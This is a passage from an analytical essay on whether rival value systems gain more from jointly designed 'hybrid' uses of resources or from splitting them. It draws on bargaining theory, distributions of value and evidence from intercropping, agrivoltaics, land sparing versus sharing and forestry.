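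The same thing can happen under Nash's rule. Suppose the welfarists, with a 20% chance of winning, could threaten to introduce foreign species that would ruin half of whatever the ecologists won, without changing how much the animals suffered. The ecologists' no-deal value would fall from 80 to 40, and Nash's rule would then give the welfarists 52 and the ecologists 73. The welfarists would take more than the whole gain from the compromise, and the ecologists would be worse off than if they had fought an opponent who made no threats, even though the threat was never carried out.

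A threat can work in this way even if it would also hurt the party that makes it. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to let players try to get a better bargain by choosing what they would do if talks failed. In Treutlein's example, two players would each get 3 if they acted in their own interests. One of them can threaten an action that would reduce its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. Bargaining from those payoffs gives the threatener 4.75 and the other player 2.5.

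Matters are worse if someone carries out a threat. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Forethought points out that bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them, and that on many moral views bad things also count for more than good ones.

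A party can lose far more from such a threat than it can gain from a hybrid. With a share p of the resources, it can gain at most 1 − p, because its relative yield can't exceed 1, but that yield can fall far below zero. Suppose that, on the party's view, using resources for what it abhors does 1,000 times as much harm as the best use of the same resources does good. Executed threats that took up 0.1% of all resources would then cancel out everything the party could have achieved with all of them. Even much milder threats could make the deal with the small minority a bad one for the majority, which gains only half a percentage point. If the harm were 10 times the good, executed threats that took up 0.05% of resources would wipe out that gain.

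Groups that refuse to make threats might lose most of their resources to groups that do, even if nobody carries one out. Groups with a shared aim may also be easier to threaten, because an opponent can target something they all dislike. Forethought thinks such groups would usually still gain from working together, but is less sure about those who care most about avoiding bad outcomes. It favors strong efforts to prevent threats, even if they require sacrifices, but doubts that every party would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

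Treutlein thinks that rational parties should refuse to give in to coercion. People also often can't credibly threaten to do something that would hurt themselves, because they would have to commit to acting against their own interests. Diffractor suggests that the bargain count only fallback actions that each side would really choose if talks failed. The welfarists would then have to show that they would introduce the foreign species even with nothing to gain from the threat. If introducing it took any effort, they presumably wouldn't, and the ecologists' no-deal value would return to 80.

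Diffractor presents this as a partial solution, partly because several fallback outcomes may fit the description. For example, if filling the staples takes no effort, the staple maker has no preference between filling them and leaving them empty. The paperclip maker could then have either 67% or 83% without a deal, and the rule doesn't determine which the two sides should bargain from. If filling the staples takes even a little effort, the staple maker would really leave them empty if talks failed, and its demand for half the resources stands.

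## Why the gain shrinks when each side wants the very best use

A and B could bargain over a hybrid that gave them 80% and 60% of their best only because somebody had already found it. In their Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such hybrids are possible in principle. But they doubt that anyone would find one with large gains for two linear value systems, because each view has a very specific best use of resources and a compromise would probably miss both.

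### Four premises and a gap

The argument runs through that essay and its companion, and has four premises:

1. Value grows in proportion to resources.
2. On each view, one highly particular use of resources is best.
3. Almost every other use is far less valuable, even if it comes fairly close.
4. The best uses on the two views are different.

If all this is true, neither side can expect much more from a compromise than from keeping its own resources.

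On a linear view, having ample resources doesn't make up for wasting them, because using them half as well as possible loses half the value. Someone with a low ceiling on value can waste just as much and still come close to that ceiling.

Linearity also helps explain why the best use would be so specific. Each region of space and time adds its value independently of the others, so the best future repeats whichever arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that this arrangement might be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A hybrid has to serve both sides within one such arrangement, since putting A's preferred arrangement next to B's only splits the resources between them.

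A use of resources that is close to the best one could still have little value if value depends on many factors that multiply together. In the essay's illustration, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Small concessions also compound. Suppose a hybrid gives each side 90% of what it wants on every factor. With six factors, each side gets 53% of its best, slightly more than the 50% from an equal split. With seven it gets 48%, and with 20 it gets 12%.

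MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses to differ even between people who seem to agree. Two classical utilitarians both want as much well-being as possible, but they may disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts to guide them, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, their agreeing would be like two people "picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack".

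The four premises don't rule out a good hybrid. Suppose A wants planets covered with flourishing cities, and B wants as many tiny, blissful computers as possible. Both uses are highly particular, but A's citizens may need the rock far beneath them only for its gravity. B could then replace much of that rock with computers, as long as the computers didn't give off too much heat. The argument therefore also needs the premise that meeting one side's exact requirements usually gets in the way of meeting the other's.

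### Agreement that runs out

The requirements of different value systems rarely conflict while everyone is still far from the best they could have. For example, hedonists and people who value satisfied preferences agree about health today, even if they would disagree about a life of uniform bliss. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each view with its own list of improvements in order of priority. Both lists might begin with easily curable diseases and extreme poverty. Much further down, the lists diverge, and pursuing a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other.

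A footnote in *No Easy Eutopia* gives a reason to expect this pattern. The theories of well-being that became popular are the ones that fit most people's intuitions about familiar lives, so they agree about those lives. They can still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones, just as curves drawn through the same few points can be far apart everywhere else.

Relative yields can collapse when the two sides' best options diverge, even if nothing gets worse. Suppose one view values pleasure and the other values preference satisfaction. A healthy, comfortable society is worth 10 on both views, but a society that perfects only one of these goods would be worth 1,000 on the view that values it and nearly 0 on the other. While 10 is the most anyone can achieve, the healthy, comfortable society gives both sides 100% of their best. Once 1,000 is achievable, the same society gives each side 1%. Splitting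 the resources equally between the two goods would give each side about 500, which is 50 times as much. Agreement about what to do today is therefore weak evidence that a good hybrid will exist later.

### Searching a trillion designs

The loss from a compromise depends on how far each side's favorite design outscores the runners-up. Suppose designers can choose among a trillion (10¹²) ways of using the same resources. Each design has a score for A and an independent score for B, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The designers want the best design that scores equally well for both.

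Suppose only one design in a million reaches a certain score on A's view. If B's scores follow the same distribution, one in a million also reaches it on B's view, and one in a trillion reaches it on both. Among a trillion designs, the best balanced hybrid should therefore have roughly a one-in-a-million score for each side, while each side's own favorite has a one-in-a-trillion score. The hybrid's relative yield is the one-in-a-million score divided by the one-in-a-trillion score.

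If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), one design in a million scores at least 4.75 standard deviations above average, and one in a trillion scores at least 7.03 above. If an average design is worth 0, the hybrid gives each side 4.75/7.03, or 68%, of the value of a one-in-a-trillion design.

With an exponential distribution, the chance that a design scores more than x is e⁻ˣ. The one-in-a-million score is therefore 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, and the one-in-a-trillion score is 27.6, the natural logarithm of a trillion. A trillion is a million squared, so its logarithm is twice as large, and the hybrid gives each side 50% of the one-in-a-trillion score.

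A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail, so extremely high scores are less rare. With an exponent of 2, the chance of scoring more than x is 1/x². One design in a million scores at least 1,000, and one in a trillion scores at least 1,000,000, so the hybrid gives each side 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%.

The table adds two cases. In one, scores are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, each side gets its scores by multiplying five factors of its own, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

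| Distribution of scores | One-in-a-million score | One-in-a-trillion score | Hybrid gives each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of five factors | 0.84 | 0.99 | 85% |
| Normal | 4.75 | 7.03 | 68% |
| Exponential | 13.8 | 27.6 | 50% |
| Lognormal | 116 | 1,135 | 10% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

An equal split gives each side about 50% in every row. A hybrid is clearly better than a split if scores are normal, about the same if they are exponential, and much worse if they are lognormal or Pareto.

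*No Easy Eutopia* uses the product of five factors as a toy model to show how narrow a target a very good future could be. The average design scores only 0.03, but the hybrid does better here than in any other row, because no design can score above 1 and a trillion designs are enough to include one that comes close to 1 on both views. With ten factors the hybrid gives each side 37%, and with 20 it gives 5%. Narrow targets are a problem for hybrids only if the search is too small to find a design that hits both sides' targets.

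If the tail is heavy, however, a larger search makes the hybrid worse relative to each side's favorite. With Pareto scores, the best balanced hybrid among 10,000 designs gives each side 10% of what its favorite would. That share falls to 0.1% among a trillion designs and 0.0001% among 10²⁴, because the hybrid improves more slowly than the favorites do. With normal scores, the share rises slowly toward 71% as the search grows.

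In the model, whether the frontier bows outward also depends on how the scores are distributed. Tomasik expects it to bow outward whenever two value systems are not complete opposites, and value systems with independent scores are not opposites. With normal scores, the best designs lie on a curve that bows outward. With exponential scores, they lie along the same straight line as the possible splits. With Pareto scores, the curve bows far inward, so a design that gives A 50% gives B only 0.0002%. The two sides would ignore such designs and split the resources, which brings the frontier back to the straight line.

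### Correlated scores and separable features

Independence is a strong assumption. If designs that are good for A also tend to be good for B, the best balanced hybrid gives both sides more. A split also gives both sides more, because each side gets some value from the other's favorite. The table compares the hybrid and the split at different correlations. For lognormal scores, the correlation is between the logarithms.

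| Correlation | Normal scores: split | Normal scores: hybrid | Lognormal scores: split | Lognormal scores: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 68% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 84% | 52% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 93% | 65% | 59% |

Both sides approach 100% as the correlation approaches 1, but a higher correlation doesn't restore the hybrid's advantage over a split. With normal scores, the hybrid's lead shrinks from 18 percentage points to 3. With lognormal scores, the hybrid is still behind the split at a correlation of 0.8.

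Hybrids do far better when the features each side cares about are separable. Suppose each design combines one of a million settings for a feature that only A cares about with one of a million settings for a feature that only B cares about. There are again a trillion designs, and one of them combines A's favorite setting with B's. Both sides get 100% however heavy the tails are, or slightly less if the two features compete for resources. In the independent model, any change that pleases B also gives A a new random score.

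The same difference matters to small minorities. The earlier design for digital minds reduced the majority's value by 0.5% and gave the minority 20%, which is plausible if the minds' welfare hardly affects their work. With independent normal scores, the majority would have to give up about 5% for the minority to get 20%. A minority with only 1% of the galaxies couldn't compensate the majority for using that design everywhere.

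### How far the best uses exceed the rest

When features aren't separable, the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of value across possible uses. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines a closely related hypothesis, "extremity of the best", which holds that the most efficient use of resources produces at least roughly a thousand times as much value per unit as almost all other likely uses.

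People can find valuable arrangements of matter even though almost all possible arrangements are worthless, because they don't choose at random. As the paper points out, General Motors produces cars even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car. The designers of a hybrid would also search deliberately, so the number of worthless designs matters little to them. They need to know how much value they lose when they move from one side's favorite design to the best design that also serves the other side.

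Some of the evidence for heavy tails comes from people's accounts of their best experiences. Dostoevsky wrote that for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy, "one could give up ten years of life". Taken literally, three such seconds would be worth 100 million times as much as three ordinary ones. *No Easy Eutopia* expresses doubt that he would really have made the trade.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. They surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 97 respondents after removing 13 who were probably bots or not answering seriously. Respondents rated their two most intense pleasures and two most intense pains from 0 to 10, then estimated how many times more intense the top experience in each pair was than the second. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure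 and pain. Among the clearest answers about pleasure, the middle half ran from 1.5 to 3.5. In simulations, lognormally distributed intensities reproduced the pattern of answers better than normally distributed ones.

Taken at face value, these answers suggest that the intensity of experiences has a very heavy tail. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the ratio between a person's two most intense experiences would have a median of 2, and the middle half of ratios would run from 1.3 to 4, which is close to what people reported. If design scores followed the same distribution, the best balanced hybrid would give each side one millionth of its best.

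The same people's ratings suggest a much smaller gap, with a median of 9.6 for the most intense pleasure and 8.5 for the second, a ratio of only 1.13. Exponentially distributed scores would produce a similar ratio for someone who remembered a few hundred experiences, and a hybrid would then match a split. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people squeeze a wide range of intense experience into the space between 9 and 10. They also accept that some respondents may exaggerate or have trouble with ratios. The answer to the hybrid question therefore ranges from one half to one millionth, depending on which of two questions about the same memories one trusts.

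Research on perception gives some support to lighter tails. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* describes the long-established finding that the smallest difference people can notice between two weights is proportional to the starting weight. Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If pleasure works this way, a design can fall well short of the maximum stimulus and lose little pleasure. For example, if pleasure starts at 0 and rises with the logarithm of some stimulus over a millionfold range, a design that provides half the maximum stimulus still provides 95% of the maximum pleasure. This leaves plenty of room to accommodate another value system.

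Berkovich and Meiran found in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws* that pleasant feelings obey Weber's law, as ordinary sensations do. The participants were few and almost all young women, according to PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, and the pictures that prompted the feelings could evoke only a limited range of intensities. In a follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, whether pleasantness or unpleasantness followed the law depended on which one the researchers asked about. The participants were undergraduates without depression.

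Even if Weber's law holds for all feelings, the logarithm doesn't necessarily follow. Wilhelm Wundt thought the law described how people compare sensations, not how strong the sensations are. Other researchers fit feelings with a power law, under which intensity need not level off as sharply. *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation* reports that a power law fitted people's discomfort well as an intruder approached them.

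Forethought adds that pleasure could be logarithmic within one kind of experience while differing enormously between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either may be vastly better than eating ice cream. A hybrid could then provide less of the right kind of experience without losing much value, but substituting a different kind could lose most of it.

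The tail must end somewhere, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation. Whether this helps a hybrid depends on where the limit is. Suppose Pareto scores with an exponent of 2 are capped at 1,000, so any design that would have scored higher scores exactly 1,000. About a million of the trillion designs then tie for best on A's view, about a million tie on B's, and about one design is in both groups. That hybrid gives each side 100% of the maximum. If the limit is 2,000, the best hybrid gives each side 50%, and if the limit is 10,000, it gives 10%. Nobody knows where the real limit is on this scale.

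People's attitudes to gambles are evidence against the best possible experience being over a thousand times as good as the best experiences of their own lives. Forethought describes a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. If you lose the gamble, you get ten years that are no better or worse than being unconscious. Someone who thought the best possible experience was more than 1,000 times as good as their own best should prefer the gamble, but intuitively the guarantee seems better, or at least not clearly worse. But people might be unable to imagine what they would give up by choosing the guarantee.

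Human experience may also be a poor guide to what designed minds could feel. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so there was more selection pressure for extreme pain than for extreme joy. Minds with a different origin might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. Comparing the value of experiences is even harder on theories that value more than pleasure. It isn't clear how to find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is 1,000 times better than enjoying a sunset.

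Forethought concludes that we should be agnostic about the hypothesis. That is more cautious than *No Easy Eutopia*, published five months earlier, which considered a heavy-tailed distribution likely. *No Easy Eutopia* also argued that uncertainty about the tail is enough to make the expected distribution heavy-tailed. The later paper warns that when we average across theories in this way, ever more extreme hypotheses come to dominate, and the expected value of the best use may end up undefined.

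A hybrid can do worse than a split even if the best use is far less than 1,000 times better than the rest. If scores are independent and lognormal, this happens once the best of the trillion designs is more than about 8.5 times as good as the median one.

The two sides can look for a good hybrid before deciding whether to split the resources. Suppose scores are equally likely to follow a normal, exponential, lognormal or Pareto distribution. Committing to the best balanced hybrid would give each side 32% of its best score on average, and an equal split would give 50%. Searching first and choosing the better option would give 54%, minus the resources used in the search.

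### Why similar views may gain less from each other

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Annie and Bob, who worship different deities, to illustrate what they call a "narcissism of small differences". The two have 100 units of resources between them, a temple takes 40, and each further unit provides one hour of worship. If either controlled everything, that person could have 60 hours. If they each build a temple with 50 units, they get only 10 hours each, but with one shared temple they get 30 each. Sharing raises each person's yield, relative to the 60 hours, from 0.17 to 0.5, but the two yields still add up to only 1, so the shared temple only makes up for the waste of dividing the resources.

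Annie and Bob disagree about a single feature and have little to gain. Now suppose two people judge a temple by six features and agree about five of them, including its beauty and its charitable work. Whether they also have little to gain depends on how the six features combine and on what the remaining disagreement is about.

| How they judge a temple | Value of the other's favorite | Equal split gives each | Best hybrid gives each |
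|---|---|---|---|
| The six add up equally, and they favor different deities | 83% | 92% | 92% |
| The six multiply, and they favor different deities | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The six multiply, and one insists on certain music while the other insists on certain architecture | 0% | 50% | Nearly 100% |

In the top row, a hybrid adds nothing, but there was little left to add because each side already gets five sixths of the possible value from the other's temple. In general, if each side values the other's favorite at a fraction v of its own, an equal split gives each (1 + v)/2, and no hybrid can add more than (1 − v)/2. The closer two views are in this sense, the less they can gain from a hybrid, because an equal split already gives each side more of the possible value.

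In the middle row, agreeing about everything except the deity does Annie no good, because even a beautiful temple with a generous congregation is worthless to her if it honors the wrong one. In the bottom row, the two agree just as much and find each other's favorite temples just as worthless, but one building with the right music and the right architecture satisfies both. Forethought's claim therefore holds when the remaining disagreement is about the same feature, but not for similar views in general.

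Similarity can also cause conflict when it makes people want the same resources. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a future that includes "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, and rivals with incompatible aims. The rivals might want societies of human-like minds, or have a different idea of flourishing. Both groups care about distant galaxies and remote periods of time, which is partly why they clash. Most other people in the model are content with the Milky Way and hardly compete with either group. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the bodhisattvas can expect about half of the distant galaxies.

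People with similar values may still gain a lot by cooperating on something other than a hybrid. In an example from Forethought's essay on moral public goods, a nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 when it supports copies of the nationalist, at 0.01 when it benefits the nation, and at 0.0001 when it goes toward a good that everyone values. If a billion compatriots each put a unit toward the nation, the nationalist gets 10 million units of value. If all 10 billion people each put a unit toward that universally valued good, the nationalist gets only 1 million.

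Without a good hybrid or a shared project, people with a linear view get little beyond what their own resources can provide. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that the holders of a particular linear altruistic view make up about ten times as large a share of people with roughly linear preferences as they do of the whole population, since most people don't have such preferences. If 1 person in 1,000 holds the view and everyone has equal resources, its holders would control about 1% of the resources held by people with linear preferences. If that group ended up with nearly all the galaxies and divided them in the same proportions, the view's holders would get about 1% of their best possible future.

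## Evidence from farms and forests

Agronomists have spent decades growing crops together and apart, and ecologists have compared farms that share land with wildlife against intensive farms that leave other land wild. Their results show how much joint production has gained in practice, and where dividing the land has done better. Nobody has run a similar test on whether a society satisfies several value systems better by using the same resources for all of them or by dividing the resources between them.

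### Two crops in one field

In intercropping, farmers grow two or more crops in the same field, either fully mixed or in alternate rows or strips. The land equivalent ratio, which is the relative yield total for crops, compares these mixtures with crops grown alone. Van der Werf and colleagues collected averages from five meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments.

| Crops | Studies | Average ratio | Land saved |
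|---|---|---|---|
| Many combinations | 100 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Many combinations, second data set | 126 | 1.30 | 23% |
| Maize and soybean | 47 | 1.32 | 24% |
| Maize and peanut | 36 | 1.31 | 24% |
| Combinations with maize | 132 in this row and the next | 1.29 | 22% |
| Combinations without maize | | 1.16 | 14% |

Individual trials vary much more. *Temporal Differentiation of Crop Growth as One of the Drivers of Intercropping* reports a set of field trials in which potatoes with maize had ratios of 1.09 and 1.13 in successive years, while oilseed rape with soybean had 1.95 and 1.65. The last two rows of the table come from *Syndromes of production in intercropping impact yield gains*, by Li, Hoffland and colleagues. They also found that mixtures produced more grain than the sole crops' yields would predict in 87% of records, by an average of 1.5 tonnes per hectare.

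Much of the gain comes from combining crops that need the same resources at different times. Chinese farmers often grow maize in strips beside an earlier crop such as wheat, which they harvest first, so each crop has less competition for light, water and nutrients during part of its growth. Yu, Stomph and colleagues (2015) found in *Temporal niche differentiation increases the land equivalent ratio of annual intercrops* that the land equivalent ratio rises as the two growing seasons overlap less. This held only for pairs that combine a plant like maize with one like wheat or soybean, which uses a different form of photosynthesis. The ratio accounts for land area but not for how long the land is used, so part of the gain comes from using a field when a single crop would leave it empty. Where the summer is long enough, a farmer could get some of that gain by growing one crop after the other.

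Crops can also draw on different supplies of nitrogen and water. Beans and other legumes get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria, which can leave more of the soil's nitrogen for a cereal. Deep-rooted plants can reach water that shallow-rooted ones can't. Li and colleagues found that the ratio was about 0.05 lower in fields with more nitrogen fertilizer, presumably because a cereal growing alone no longer ran short of nitrogen. The two grasses in de Wit and van den Bergh's pots evidently had few such differences, since their total stayed near 1.

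An experiment exaggerates the ratio if its sole crops yield less than they could have. Van der Werf and colleagues warn that this can happen when researchers plant the sole crops too sparsely. But some mixtures do allow denser planting. Crowded maize grown alone has thin stems and tends to fall over, whereas maize beside low peanut plants gets more light and grows thicker stems.

### The best single crop and the best land

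People who want only grain have less reason to mix crops. INRAE's *Using intercropping systems for sustainable global agricultural production* (2023) describes a synthesis of 226 experiments in which two-crop mixtures needed 19% less land than the same crops grown separately to produce the same grain. But the mixtures yielded 4% less grain and 4% fewer calories than the more productive of the two crops grown alone. They produced about as much protein as that crop on average, and more in 47% of cases. Wageningen University's *The productive performance of intercropping* (2023) concludes that mixtures do well for people who want a variety of products.

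Rival value systems resemble a buyer who wants only maize and another who wants only soybeans, so the saving in land is the relevant figure for them. Van der Werf and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper limit, because buyers may want the crops in different proportions from those the mixture supplies. In their example, a mixed hectare produced as much maize as 0.75 hectares of maize alone and as much soybean as 0.50 hectares of soybean alone, which saved 20% of the land. If the buyers need 0.75 hectares' worth of each crop, the farmer has to add a quarter of a hectare of soybean and uses 1.25 hectares instead of 1.5, a saving of 17%.

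Another advantage of sole crops is that farmers can grow each one where it does best. Chen, Guilpart and Makowski (2026), in *High potential contribution of intercropping to soybean and maize self-sufficiency in Europe*, estimated how much this matters across the European Union. They assumed relative yields under intercropping of 0.79 for maize and 0.56 for soybean, a total of 1.35, which would save 26% of the land in a single field. They then predicted yields across the continent from local climate and calculated how much land it would take to grow half the soybeans the EU uses.

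Mixed fields would need 13.1 million hectares and would also produce 63.7 million tonnes of maize. Sole crops would need 16.5 million hectares to match both harvests, so the mixture would save 21% of the land. This gives a total of 1.26, so about a quarter of the gain disappears once sole crops can be grown in different places. If farmers sowed and harvested both crops at the same time, the saving would drop to 18%. The estimate may still overstate the mixture's advantage, because soybean went to the land that would produce the most soybean, even if that land was better still for maize. A mixture has to beat sole crops on well-chosen land, just as a hybrid good has to beat the best split after trade.

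### Solar panels over crops

Farmers can also put solar panels above their crops, a practice called agrivoltaics. Researchers use the same ratio here, with electricity in place of the second crop. The panels and the plants compete for light, so the total depends on how much yield the plants lose in the shade.

In experiments, crops respond very differently to shade. Berries and other fruits do better when they lose up to 30% of their sunlight. As shade increases, leafy vegetables, potatoes and cereals such as wheat at first lose a smaller share of their yield than of their light. Maize and beans lose a lot of yield even in slight shade.

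The table shows what such responses could mean for panels that intercept 30% of the light. The yield losses are invented, and the panels' relative yield of 0.30 assumes that a full solar farm would intercept all the light.

| Crop under the panels | Crop's relative yield | Electricity's relative yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries that lose nothing | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Lettuce that loses 15% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
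| Maize that loses 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The shared field beats a split only if the crop loses a smaller fraction of its yield than of its light. Real totals can be higher than these because ordinary solar farms lose some light through the gaps between panels. If a full solar farm intercepted only 60% of the light, panels that intercepted 30% would have a relative yield of 0.50, and even the maize field would have a total of 1.10.

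The ratio doesn't measure changes in crop quality, which could make the crop harder to sell. It also doesn't show whether farmers will keep growing much food once the panels are up. To reduce that risk, Italy has limited panels in such fields to 40% of the ground.

### Farms that share land with wildlife

Conservationists disagree about whether farmers should make room for wild species on their farms or grow as much food as possible on less land, so that the rest can stay wild. Ecologists call the first strategy land sharing, which closely resembles joint production, and the second land sparing, which closely resembles a split.

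Green, Cornell and colleagues (2005), in *Farming and the fate of wild nature*, proposed a way to choose between them. Researchers measure a species' population density on unfarmed land and on farms with low, medium and high yields. They fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate the species' total population under different plans that produce the same amount of food. Which plan is better depends on the shape of the curve.

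For example, suppose a region has to produce half the food it could if farmers used all of it as intensively as possible. They can farm the whole region at half the maximum yield, or half the region at the maximum yield. Suppose also that the species can't live on the most intensive farms. The table gives its population under each plan, as a percentage of what it would be with no farming.

| How the species' density falls as yield rises | Sharing | Sparing | Relative yield total for sharing |
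|---|---|---|---|
| Steeply at first | 25% | 50% | 0.75 |
| In a straight line | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Slowly at first | 75% | 50% | 1.25 |

The last column adds the relative yield of food, which is 0.50 in every row, to the relative yield of the species. Sharing is better exactly when this total is above 1. A species that disappears when farmers clear a little undergrowth belongs in the top row, and one that tolerates all but the most intensive farming belongs in the bottom row.

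In 2011 Ben Phalan and colleagues published a test of the model on birds and trees in Ghana and northern India, and found that land sparing was better for most species. Mongabay's *Controversial study finds intensive farming partnered with strict protected areas is best* (2011) quotes them as adding that their results were "not enough to argue that land sparing is the optimal strategy" everywhere.

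Other researchers have since applied the model in Uganda, Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, Uruguay and Kazakhstan. *What Have We Learned from the Land Sparing-sharing Model?* (Phalan, 2018) reviews the results for more than 1,500 species of birds, trees and dung beetles. In every study, most species would have larger populations if farmers grew the same amount of food on as little land as possible and left as much native vegetation as possible. This was especially true of species that live in only a small part of the world. The chocolate-backed kingfisher, for example, does poorly even on the most varied Ghanaian farms that grow crops among trees.

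Phalan suggests that most species are fairly specialized and depend on conditions that farming easily disrupts. Some species live most densely on lightly farmed land, such as grassland with a few grazing animals. But farming this lightly everywhere would produce too little food to meet current demand.

Many earlier studies had counted the species living on a farm, which made sharing look better because a species that has declined by 99% still counts as present. It would be the same mistake to judge a society of blissful sages by whether it contains any wisdom, rather than how much.

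### Disagreements about the evidence

Other reviews are less favorable to sparing. Augustiny, Frehner and colleagues (2025) examined 57 studies in *Empirical evidence supports neither land sparing nor land sharing*. According to NCAT's *Meta-analysis Explores How Agriculture Can Best Protect Biodiversity* (2025), 27 of these studies compared the two strategies, and more than half of those found that a combination suited to the place worked best.

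*Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* argues that most studies with mixed results can't support a conclusion. Some only record which species are present. Others leave out natural habitat or high-yield farms, or compare plans that produce different amounts of food. If a plan produces less food in one place, farmers will probably clear land elsewhere to make up for it. According to the paper, every known study without these faults found sparing better than sharing.

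The people who set these conditions also favor sparing, but the conditions are reasonable. A relative yield total would be meaningless if it left out part of one side's loss or didn't measure either side's best use.

The two reviews may also conflict less than they appear to, because combining sharing and sparing can work better than either alone. *Using the natural capital framework to integrate biodiversity* describes a plan with three kinds of land: high-yield farms, wild land, and some very low-yield farmland for species that depend on disturbed ground. Recent research suggests that this plan may do better than either sharing or ordinary sparing. The low-yield farms resemble a hybrid use of some of the resources, while the rest are divided between the uses each side prefers.

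Part of the disagreement is over what the terms mean. *Biodiversity conservation through land sparing or sharing*, a review of 96 papers, found seven definitions of sharing and five of sparing. Field studies, models and reviews also tended to reach different conclusions.

Critics raise further problems with the model itself, and *Land Sparing Versus Land Sharing* (2014) lists several. One is scale, because the basic model multiplies a species' density by the area of each kind of land, as if every hectare were independent of its neighbors. But a small reserve surrounded by intensive farms may lose animals that can't cross the farms to find mates, and wildlife-friendly farmland could connect such reserves. Researchers have extended the model to include the effects of habitat edges and the arrangement of land, and Phalan says others have proposed adding animal movement. The same problem would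 arise for a value system that cared about how its galaxies were connected, since the value of a share would then depend on more than its size.

Another criticism is that the model measures food production, although people go hungry for other reasons too. Much of the American maize crop, for example, feeds livestock or becomes fuel. Phalan accepts this but replies that the model was meant only to show how different ways of growing the same food affect wild species.

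### Whether spared land stays wild

Sparing also helps only if the land farmers no longer need stays wild. The ecologist William Laurance, whom Mongabay interviewed about the 2011 study, broadly agreed with its conclusions but pointed out that people are encroaching on many protected areas in the tropics. He therefore thought the choice might depend on the place.

Higher yields don't protect land by themselves. The plant scientist Norman Borlaug predicted that the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution would save 560 million hectares from farming. Phalan cites an estimate that they saved about 20 million, only 2 million of them forest. The savings were small because the higher yields mostly went into producing more and cheaper food. Phalan concludes that governments need to protect land directly, for example by zoning it or paying people to conserve it.

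In *How imperfect can land sparing be before land sharing is more favourable*, Balmford, Green and colleagues (2018) examine how much of this failure can occur before sharing becomes better than sparing. In the top row of the table above, sharing supports 25% of the species' original population, and sparing supports 50% if all the spared land stays wild. Sparing therefore remains better until people clear half of the spared land. For a more sensitive species that had only 10% of its original population under sharing, sparing would remain better until people cleared four fifths of that land.

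Sharing can also break down. Phalan notes that low-yield farms with a lot of wildlife often lose money even with subsidies, and that their owners tend to abandon them or farm them more intensively. Either arrangement could also break down between rival value systems. A faction could seize the galaxies it had left to the other side, or stop maintaining the features of a shared design that only the other side wanted.

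### Specialized stands in a shared forest

In 1936 Frank Waugh, a professor at Massachusetts State College, proposed that farmers plant beans between their rows of corn. Behan (1967), in *The Succotash Syndrome, or Multiple Use*, traces multiple-use forestry to this idea and others like it. Foresters came to believe that the same forest should supply timber, recreation and other benefits. Behan named this belief after succotash, a dish of corn and beans, and thought foresters treated the belief as nearly sacred.

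Vincent and Binkley (1993), in *Efficient Multiple-Use Forestry May Require Land-Use Specialization*, showed that a forest can serve several uses best when each stand (a patch of trees that foresters manage as a unit) serves only one. The result depends on how quickly one use of a stand reduces its value for the other. For example, a road and a little logging might ruin the quiet of a stand while producing little timber. Further logging would then add a lot of timber and do little more harm to the quiet.

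Suppose each of two identical stands can provide 100 units of timber or 100 units of recreation. If managing a stand for both provides only 35 units of each, two such stands provide 70 of each, while using one stand for timber and the other for recreation provides 100 of each. If a stand managed for both could provide 60 units of each, two would provide 120 of each, and specialization would be a mistake. Boscolo, in *Multiple Use Management of Tropical Forests*, also argues for specializing land use.

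Because the stands in this example are identical, the gain from specialization comes entirely from keeping the two uses apart, not from matching each use to suitable land. The forest as a whole would provide both timber and recreation, just as the universe as a whole might contain both bliss and wisdom even if the two sides had simply split it.

### What carries over to rival value systems

The relative yield total works for value systems as it does for crops, and it can mislead in the same way. An agronomist who plants the sole crop too sparsely overstates the value of a mixture. A designer would likewise overstate the value of a hybrid by comparing it with a mediocre version of each side's favorite use.

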